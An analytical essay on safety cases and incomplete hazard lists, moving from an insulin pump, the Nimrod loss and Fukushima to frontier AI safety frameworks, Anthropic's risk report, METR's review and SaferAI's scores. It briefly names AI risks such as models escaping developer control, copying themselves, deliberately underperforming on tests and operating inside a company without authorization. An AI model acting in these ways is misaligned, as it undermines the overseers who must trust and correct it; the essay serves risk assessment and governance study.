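In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) works through a simplified case for an insulin infusion pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The reader needs context to interpret this claim, so a design document identifies the pump and the user's guide describes routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from each hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a British standard. A developer meets it by reducing each risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

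The developer then looks for ways the pump could harm someone and records them in a hazard log. Hawkins's log lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection caused by the pump. For each hazard, the developer makes a sub-claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The developer keeps splitting these sub-claims into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. For low blood sugar, a narrower claim might be that the pump cannot deliver more than a set dose in an hour, with test results as the evidence.

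Some risk always remains, because a motor can fail in a way that no test has covered. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept this residual risk or spend more to reduce it. The decision is harder to ignore when a named person is responsible for it.

### The claim that the list is complete

The core of the pump's safety case is a short argument:

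1. The hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.
2. The developer has reduced the risk from each of these as far as is reasonably practicable.
3. The pump is therefore adequately safe.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps alone, because it also requires that no hazard missing from the log adds much risk.

Suppose a regulator allows at most five serious injuries per million days of use. Low blood sugar causes two, high blood sugar one and infection one, so the pump passes with a total of four. If allergic reactions to the pump's materials cause another three, the true total is seven. All three sub-claims are still true, and further tests of the motor would not reveal the problem.

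The developer can leave some hazards off the list, such as someone dropping the pump on a foot, as long as all the unlisted hazards together cause no more than one serious injury per million days. This claim is more modest than saying the list is complete, but it is still difficult to support, because the developer has to put an upper limit on the total risk from hazards that nobody has named.

The wording of a safety case can hide this step. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, repeats a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly about cases that claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log. Kelly complained that the real argument is often less tidy. The word "identified" is a further problem because the claim becomes easier to prove when the developer has found fewer hazards,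 and a developer with an empty log could make it truthfully.

Experience with aircraft suggests that safety arguments tend to go wrong by not covering every hazard. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Its flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, a possibility the designers had not dealt with.

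### Answering a challenge to the list

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) separates defeaters into three kinds by what they attack, and each could apply to the claim that the pump's log is complete. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report of a patient who reacted to the pump's plastic. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as a discovery that the team searched for hazards using an out-of-date design. An undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning. For example, the team's care does not show that the log is complete, because even a careful search can miss hazards.

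Hawkins raises two such challenges to the pump's log. The first is the general worry that the search may have missed a hazard. The second is specific evidence from earlier pumps that some patients have allergic reactions to the materials. The developer cannot refute the second, so it adds allergic reaction to the log and gives it its own sub-claim. To answer the first, the developer provides evidence that qualified people followed a defined method and that others reviewed their work, and it sets up a way for users to report new hazards once the pump is in use.

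Adding the allergy entry deals with allergies, but the omission should make a reviewer more worried about the rest of the log. People in the industry already knew about these reactions, and the team still missed them. Before accepting that the log is complete, the reviewer should find out how that happened and whether the same mistake could have caused the team to miss other hazards.

Evidence about the method is also fairly weak by itself, since experienced teams using HAZOP miss hazards too. The case would be more convincing if a second team started from scratch and found no important new hazards, or if the developer checked the log against injury reports from similar pumps. Either check could easily reveal missing hazards, so a good result means more. User reports work well for a pump, because the first few allergic reactions would be a warning and most of those patients would recover.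 They are much less useful for a hazard that destroys a whole plant the first time it occurs.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule under which a safety case is unfinished until its developers have either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Developers can reduce a doubt about whether the hazard list is complete, but they usually can't refute it, so someone has to accept what remains, just as the risk owner accepts the residual risk from a listed hazard.

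### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that had entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot air duct, in a bay with no fire-suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

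The Nimrod's safety case was compiled between 2001 and 2005 to meet a new military requirement. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, describes how the work was done. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

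The list included the risk of a fuel fire at the hot duct as hazard H73. BAE had left it open and unclassified, and the project team later rated it "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave found it plainly was not. The case understated this hazard, so a longer list would not have helped. The case also failed to address the lack of fire suppression in that bay. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave added that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. The crews and mechanics knew more than anyone about how the aircraft leaked and how people actually used it.

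Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those who held it treated the safety case as paperwork. Thirty years without a disaster of this kind is only weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of one had been 9.5% every year, there would have been a 5% chance of avoiding one for 30 years. The aircraft had also changed. Engineers had added the hot duct's branch for cooling equipment in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the RAF had flown its ageing Nimrods harder since the late 1990s. In 2004 a duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

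He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the accident. This is probably right, though hindsight makes it easier to say. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them within the armed forces and giving front-line staff a major part. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still describes safety cases as good practice.

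### The tsunami at Fukushima

Nuclear engineers set a "design basis", which Bloomfield and Rushby define as the worst surrounding conditions that a system has to cope with. Japan licensed the Fukushima Daiichi plant under its own rules rather than through a British-style safety case, but the plant's defences relied on a similar argument. If the worst tsunami would be a certain height, and the plant could withstand a tsunami that high, it was safe from tsunamis.

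The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was designed in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on waves that had reached a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the design height to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres struck the site, where the buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Water flooded emergency generators and electrical switchgear, the cooling systems failed, and three reactors melted down.

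TEPCO had received several warnings. In 2002 a government earthquake research body announced that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers used that assumption to calculate that water could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers doubted the assumption and asked a committee of civil engineers to study it. Geologists had meanwhile traced sand left far inland by a tsunami in 869, and one of them raised this at a regulator's meeting in 2009. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

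Asking for more study was defensible, since experts disagreed about the assumption and a high sea wall would have taken years to build. Doing almost nothing in the meantime is much harder to defend. Watertight doors, or spare generators and switchgear further uphill, would have cost far less than a wall and would have helped even without agreement on the exact height of the wave. An emergency generator on slightly higher ground survived, and its power kept reactors 5 and 6 from melting down.

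An inspector checking whether the plant could withstand 5.7 metres of water might have found nothing wrong. The 2008 calculation was a rebutting defeater against the design height itself. If TEPCO had been required to record it as one, managers could still have disagreed with it, but they would have had to write down their reasons, and the regulator could have read them three years earlier.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

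Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against relying on safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She summarized her argument in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest (confirmation bias), and she thinks reviewers do the same. She considers most of the published safety cases she has seen to be incorrect, and prefers rules that tell companies exactly what to do, based on past accidents.

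Supporters of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, dismiss some objections as resting on false premises but call this one credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of the bias.

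The dispute is over whether detailed rules would do better. Leveson argued in the same thread that a company following a required process doesn't choose what evidence to present, so the bias cannot arise. Peter Bernard Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist, asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs under such rules would not "suffer from it in spades". Ladkin has a point, because even when a rule obliges a team to analyse every sensor, the team still has to judge how likely a failure is and how bad its effects would be. Boeing and its regulator worked under detailed rules and got these judgements wrong for the 737 MAX. Rules based on past accidents are also a list, and they omit whatever has not happened yet. Their advantage is that a company cannot quietly drop a hazard listed in them. Leveson reports that some American companies wanted safety cases because they hoped to avoid the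 hazard analysis that existing rules required.

One response is to have developers look for problems in their own safety case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search systematically for defeaters and document the search. They also suggest writing a "countercase", a full argument that the system is unsafe. Hawkins wants developers to challenge each level of the argument as they write it, while the design can still change, instead of leaving this to a reviewer at the end.

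The record of these challenges is useful only if it is kept. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells staff to close and mark a hazard that no longer applies rather than delete it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, covering why someone raised or dismissed it, the assumptions behind that judgement and how serious the doubt was. It also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which are presumably weak objections that make a case look well tested. A developer could list and refute 50 of these without mentioning the one that matters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the kinds of doubt that appear in published cases, so reviewers can check a new case against them. But published cases probably contain few of the doubts that their authors missed or chose not to print.

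Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop Britain's offshore safety regime, thinks the main protection is a regulator who challenges the case rigorously. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* he says that Britain and Australia already work this way and that Leveson gives this too little attention. Leveson's answer is partly about money. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, Norway had about 100 for 105 installations, and the United States had about 60 for 3,500. With so few inspectors, an American regulator could hardly read the cases, let alone challenge them. Independent advice also does little good if the adviser doesn't read the reports, as happened with the Nimrod.

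Developers can also state how confident they are in each part of the argument. Hawkins keeps the argument about hazards separate from the reasons for trusting it, so that a long account of staff qualifications cannot hide a weak claim about infection. Putting numbers on confidence can show which part is weakest. A reviewer might be 99% sure of each of the pump's three sub-claims but only 80% sure that the log omits nothing important. She can't be more than 80% sure that the whole argument is sound, and more evidence about infection would not raise that limit. But the 80% is a judgement, and *Defeater Cards* cautions that people can manipulate such figures to look rigorous.

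Bias also does more damage when nobody looks at the case again. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should last from early design until the system goes out of use. Its owners should treat a burst duct or a new tsunami calculation as a reason to reopen the argument, but they have an incentive not to, because doing so may mean grounding aircraft or shutting down a reactor.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

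Nobody has shown convincingly whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, who favour them, say that industries adopt them on "face validity", meaning the method looks as though it should work.

Leveson points out that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases, and that Britain's low rate of workplace accidents predates safety cases by at least a century. In a 2011 paper, she also wrote that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data do not support it. He also doubts that submarines are a fair comparison, because one navy runs a few similar classes of vessel, while many companies run oil platforms that differ in almost every respect. The same objection applies to crediting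 safety cases with Britain's good record.

Major disasters are too rare to show whether safety cases work. Suppose a country's oil platforms have one disaster per decade on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. Over 20 years, the expected number would fall from two to one. But even if safety cases had no effect, there would be a 41% chance of at most one disaster in that time, so a good 20 years would prove little. Minor injuries are more common, but a company can be very good at preventing falls on the stairs and still neglect its gas pipes, and Wilkinson notes that minor injuries do not track the risk of a major explosion.

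The best evidence is about companies' practices rather than their accident rates. A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organizations had never examined their operations so systematically before. The review found mixed views on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

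Safety work can also make matters worse. *Probative Blindness* describes organizations that work hard on safety while their beliefs about it become less accurate, and the Nimrod's safety case seems to be an example. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want researchers to test the claims about how safety cases are supposed to help, one at a time. Researchers could do this without waiting for disasters. They could give several teams the same design with a few hazards hidden in it, ask only some of them to write a safety case, and count how many hazards each team finds.

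## Which AI catastrophes get listed and assessed

To argue that a model is safe, an AI developer needs a list of hazards, as the maker of the insulin pump did. A general-purpose model presents far more hazards than the pump, which does one job, because the model can write software, advise a chemist or run part of a company. Yet lawmakers and developers have mostly settled on lists of three or four hazards.

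### Five lists

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a company's policy for finding and handling catastrophic risks. Every signatory must assess four risks named in the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

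California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. If a model contributed to ten deaths a month in different hospitals, those deaths would not meet this definition, however long they continued. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

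The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lists four risks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, with amateurs making known weapons and well-funded teams making new ones. The other two are AI that automates research and misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Less understood dangers, such as a model that copies itself or deliberately does badly on tests, go on a separate research list.

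Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without additional safeguards. In an early 2025 version, which Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the company said it could set these levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm.

| List | Entries | Who can change it | Test for an entry | What outsiders see |
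|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, plus others the developer finds | The AI Office oversees revisions; developers add their own entries | Large-scale harm that the model could cause | The AI Office gets the framework; the public may get a summary |
| California's SB 53 | Three kinds of incident | The state legislature | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident | A published framework, with redactions |
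| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | The board, after consulting a trust that oversees the company | High expected damage and a clear role for AI | The policy, a change log and redacted risk reports |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | The company's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | All five of its criteria | The framework and reports on major models |
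| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misalignment and AI research | The company | A foreseeable path to severe harm | The framework and reports on major models |

Cyberattacks appear on every list except Anthropic's. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for them, although the company put offensive cyber operations among four risks that the law should prioritize in a proposal for legislation. A listed risk can affect what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

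Companies can also drop entries from their lists. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, covered persuasion, but the 2025 version took it off the tracked list. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says it explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code. The EU list seems to have brought back a subject that the company's own criteria had excluded.

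Five lists vary less than they seem to, because their writers borrow from each other. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, and companies now write frameworks to match those laws. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a broader list of six: CBRN, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Gradual loss of control and environmental risk fit badly into SB 53, which requires a single incident, and into OpenAI's test, which requires harm to be immediate or irreversible. Slow harms may deserve different rules, which someone would then have to write.

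### One assessment from start to finish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the company's first under its rewritten policy. The section on automated research shows how the company reaches a judgment about a listed risk. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

In this threat model, AI could take over most research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. A government that got far ahead might gain a sudden military advantage. AI systems with dangerous goals could use the new technology against people, or progress in AI could become so fast that many other risks arrived at once. Anthropic thinks this is the threat most likely to transform the world, but its staff did not agree on a probability.

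The next item is a capability threshold. Under the July version of the policy, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the February wording in April because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to reach.

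No test measures whether a model could replace a whole laboratory. Anthropic therefore used AI research as a proxy for all other fields and compared the model with one entry-level researcher.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | Solved about 21 on average |
| First set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out an entry-level researcher's ability |
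| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months |

The first set of research tasks had become too easy to show further improvement, and on the second the model had passed the limit. Passing that limit did not show that the model had reached the capability threshold, because an entry-level researcher can do far less than an entire research staff. But much of the argument then depended on the survey and Anthropic's general judgement. The company acknowledged that its conclusion was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests.

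The company needed few safeguards against this threat because it judged the model not capable enough, but it continued to monitor the model's research ability and check for dangerous goals. It rated the risk "very low" and concluded that its AI development and deployment to date had been worth the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve such reports. The board and the trust must also approve a report if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers already pose similar risks.

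Customers were already using Claude Opus 4.6 when the report came out, so the report defended a decision Anthropic had already made. Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to write a safety case before a major decision. The policy does require a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

### The outside review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section with access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict (METR, 2026). It criticized the survey's framing, small sample and coarse answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before being able to automate it fully.

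Anthropic had asked staff whether there was a better than 50% chance that the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. All 16 would still have answered "no" if each had put the chance at 40%. Even if the company had drawn 15 people at random from a large staff and all had answered "no", up to 18% of the staff could still have thought "yes", at the usual 95% confidence level.

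METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had suggested this and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), kept its criticism of the report's evidence. The review is a good example of outside scrutiny, but it appeared in May and relied partly on the absence of public reports. That evidence only becomes available after release, so it would not help with a catastrophe in the first week.

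Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that would stop a reader from judging its conclusion. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so for the next report, in August.

The August report covered a stronger model that Anthropic was using internally and had no plans to release. The company had rated the risk from misaligned AI "very low but not negligible" in February, and it now raised that rating to "low". In a passage that Axios quotes, it said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

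The company also disclosed a failure in its protections against bioweapons, a risk it had always listed. Over eleven months, it ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That period probably included February, when the first risk report named real-time filters as a main protection against such weapons. Like the fuel-fire hazard on the Nimrod, this risk was listed but understated.

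### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They compared the frameworks of 12 developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, with equal weight given to each of the four areas. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard). One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

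Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk modelling (working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm), Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the rest scored between 4% and 29%. Meta did best because it published concrete scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help. No developer published probabilities or severities for its scenarios.

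The 12 developers scored lowest on finding unknown risks, all between 0% and 10%. The researchers looked for a commitment to open-ended red teaming, in which people search a model for dangers without a fixed list. Amazon and G42 mentioned that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for discovering a new category.

A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score only 10% on unknown risks, because no existing framework scored higher on that criterion.

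Developers also gave weak reasons for leaving risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Cohere said it left out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considered research on their likelihood too immature, though that is only a reason to be uncertain about them.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful developer with a vague document scores badly. Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the researchers gave no credit for this because it was not in the company's framework. The scores can also overrate a company that doesn't do what its document says. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, so readers may want to treat that ranking with some caution.

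### Whether later frameworks changed the picture

The ratings cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and predate the 2026 frameworks of all three leading developers. Nobody seems to have scored the new versions with the same method, but some changes would probably raise the scores. Anthropic must now state its criteria for choosing which threats to assess. Google DeepMind (2025) now explains how it identifies risks systematically and decides whether they are acceptable. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the capability levels that the company added in April 2026 to give earlier warning, but calls the new governance section thin and says accountability to outsiders is still limited.

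Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that standards could slip across the industry if each company measured its risk against its competitors'.

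An earlier version of the policy also promised a "compelling case" that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. The current version's requirements for risk reports don't include that promise. Reports must instead give the criteria for selecting threats. This is more honest, since the old promise was nearly impossible to keep, but the company no longer has to argue that the dangers it omits are small.

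Outside organizations have begun to do some of the assessment. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study that METR ran in early 2026 of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four developers' answers are easier to compare because one outside body asked them all the same question. The pilot covered only one danger, an AI system operating inside a company without authorization, and the developers' lists already included it.

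### Building a list from the system's parts

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to produce a fuller list by starting from the AI system instead of well-known dangers. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor core. The method normally relies on failure rates for pumps, valves and other components. Neural networks don't divide into parts like this, so the method needs a different starting point.

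Assessors begin with a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", which include its capabilities, its knowledge, and its affordances (the tools and access it has). For each aspect, they look for hazards and trace how those could spread through society. They reason both forward from aspects to harms and backward from harms to the aspects that would make them possible.

In one pathway, a model with coding ability, knowledge of electricity grids and internet access finds a flaw in a control system. A substation shuts down, the failure spreads, and hospitals lose power. Assessors place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, because they lack the data for exact figures. They might estimate a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and 100 to 1,000 deaths if the pathway occurs. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.01 and 1 a year. A range that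 wide can still separate urgent pathways from trivial ones. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues say the taxonomy gives "systematic hazard coverage". It is more systematic than picking four familiar threats, and assessors who use it have to consider combinations that nobody has publicized. But like the guide words in a HAZOP, it only gives a team places to look for hazards.

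A team also can't examine every combination. Even with only ten capabilities, ten fields of knowledge, ten affordances and ten areas of society, there are 10,000 combinations. At 15 minutes each, they would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. Assessors therefore use their judgement to choose a sample of hazards, which guarantees nothing about the hazards they leave out. Two teams could check the coverage by applying the taxonomy to the same model separately and comparing their lists, as the auditors did with the two defence contractors.

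The method's designers accept that wholly unforeseen risks are hard for any assessment to cover, and they want assessors to leave an ample margin for them. The size of that margin is also a judgement, and it could easily matter more than all the careful estimates in the workbook.

### Whether the frameworks imply too much confidence

Rogero also worked with Collman and Brewer on the essay that quotes Google DeepMind's method. The three reviewed five company frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, but the essay gives only their own views.

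Collman and colleagues start from the fact that most projects have a known worst case. A bridge collapse, for example, will not kill a billion people. Nobody knows the worst case for advanced AI, and the developers themselves discuss human extinction. Any list of foreseeable dangers will be incomplete, so guarding against everything on it does not show that the total risk is acceptable. Developers keep building more powerful models without estimating the total risk, and so act as if the unlisted part were small. Collman and colleagues think nothing in the frameworks justifies that confidence.

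They want developers to estimate the chance that they will fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, fail to detect it, or fail to guard against it. Write *a*, *d* and *m* for these chances, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that a dangerous capability gets through is then

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)(1 − *m*)

If *a* is 10% and the other two are 5%, the result is about 19%. Perfect tests and perfect safeguards would reduce it only to 10%, because nobody tests for a capability they have not thought of.

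Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In 2025, Anthropic said in its policy that highly persuasive AI was a potential risk, but that it did not understand the risk well enough to include it in its commitments. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that no unevaluated threat was substantial. Collman and colleagues are right that these two positions conflict. Good reason to think the risk is below 1% would justify leaving persuasion out, but a lack of understanding does not.

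The demand for numbers is harder to meet. Any figure for *a* would be largely a guess, and a company under commercial pressure could guess low. Collman and colleagues reply, with some justification, that critics can challenge a published guess but not an unstated assumption. The HAZOP audits also offer at least a rough check. Experienced teams missed a tenth or more of the hazards in plants that engineers understood well, so a developer who put *a* at 0.1% would have to justify such a low figure.

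The essay is less convincing when it uses mature industries as the standard. It praises the nuclear industry's deep understanding and layers of protection, but TEPCO did almost nothing in response to its own tsunami calculation before the Fukushima accident. The essay also assumes that superintelligent AI built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. A reader can reject that assumption and still accept the narrower argument, which requires only that the unlisted risk might be large.

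### The case for a short list

Anthropic answers part of this criticism in its February report, arguing that close attention to a few threats produces better analysis and safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that the resulting safeguards often work against other threats too. For example, protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft prevents thieves from misusing them for a biological weapon, a cyberattack or something nobody has thought of.

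Staff can also work out what to measure more easily when a threat is concrete. For example, they can test whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, even if the test soon becomes too easy. Engineers can do very little when asked only whether there are any other threats.

Anthropic gives priority to threats that are both likely and highly damaging, and that AI clearly makes more dangerous. It also favours threats that would give little warning or whose study would help with others. These are reasonable ways to divide limited staff time. Anthropic also considers whether a scenario makes sense in light of history, so it gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or caused little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. This excludes far-fetched scenarios, but it has the same weakness as the Federal Reserve's rule that a plausible recession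 must resemble past ones.

On balance, the argument for concentrating on a few threats is a sound basis for deciding what to study first, but not for judging total risk. A developer could accept the argument, rate each threat on its short list, and still say that it has no good estimate of the risk from everything else.

### What safety engineers object to

Safety engineers have raised a different problem: when developers look for hazards. Feakins and colleagues find that proposed safety cases for AI mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. The developer then argues that it tested the model and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe largely because engineers made careful choices while designing it, and firing birds into it is only one step in confirming its safety. For AI, the corresponding choices include what goes into the training data and whether to adopt a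 design whose reasoning people can't read.

The timing of the search affects which hazards get listed. A team that starts just before release will concentrate on what users might do with the model and may overlook hazards that arise during training. If it finds a serious one, removing the cause may mean retraining the model at great expense. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem, because its risk reports also cover some models that only its own staff use, but the reports still assess models that already exist.

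Feakins and colleagues also criticize gaps in the arguments. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on test results, with no reasoning to connect the two. Readers need that reasoning to judge whether the tests covered the attacks that matter.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that the person who approves a release may not understand the safety case for it. Writing a good safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system. That evidence is weaker now that developers work under great time pressure and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through. The researchers suggest that decision-makers show they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, and keep a record of what they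 do not understand. They have tried the method on only two scenarios and have not yet tested real decision-makers. The record seems especially useful, since an executive who writes "I do not know what else this model could do" has at least acknowledged that the listed scenarios may be incomplete.

### How far the comparison with banks goes

Banks and AI developers make many of the same mistakes when they list risk scenarios. They favour familiar dangers, have a financial interest in mild assumptions, and can lower the measured risk without lowering the real one. But banks have a protection against incomplete lists that AI developers lack.

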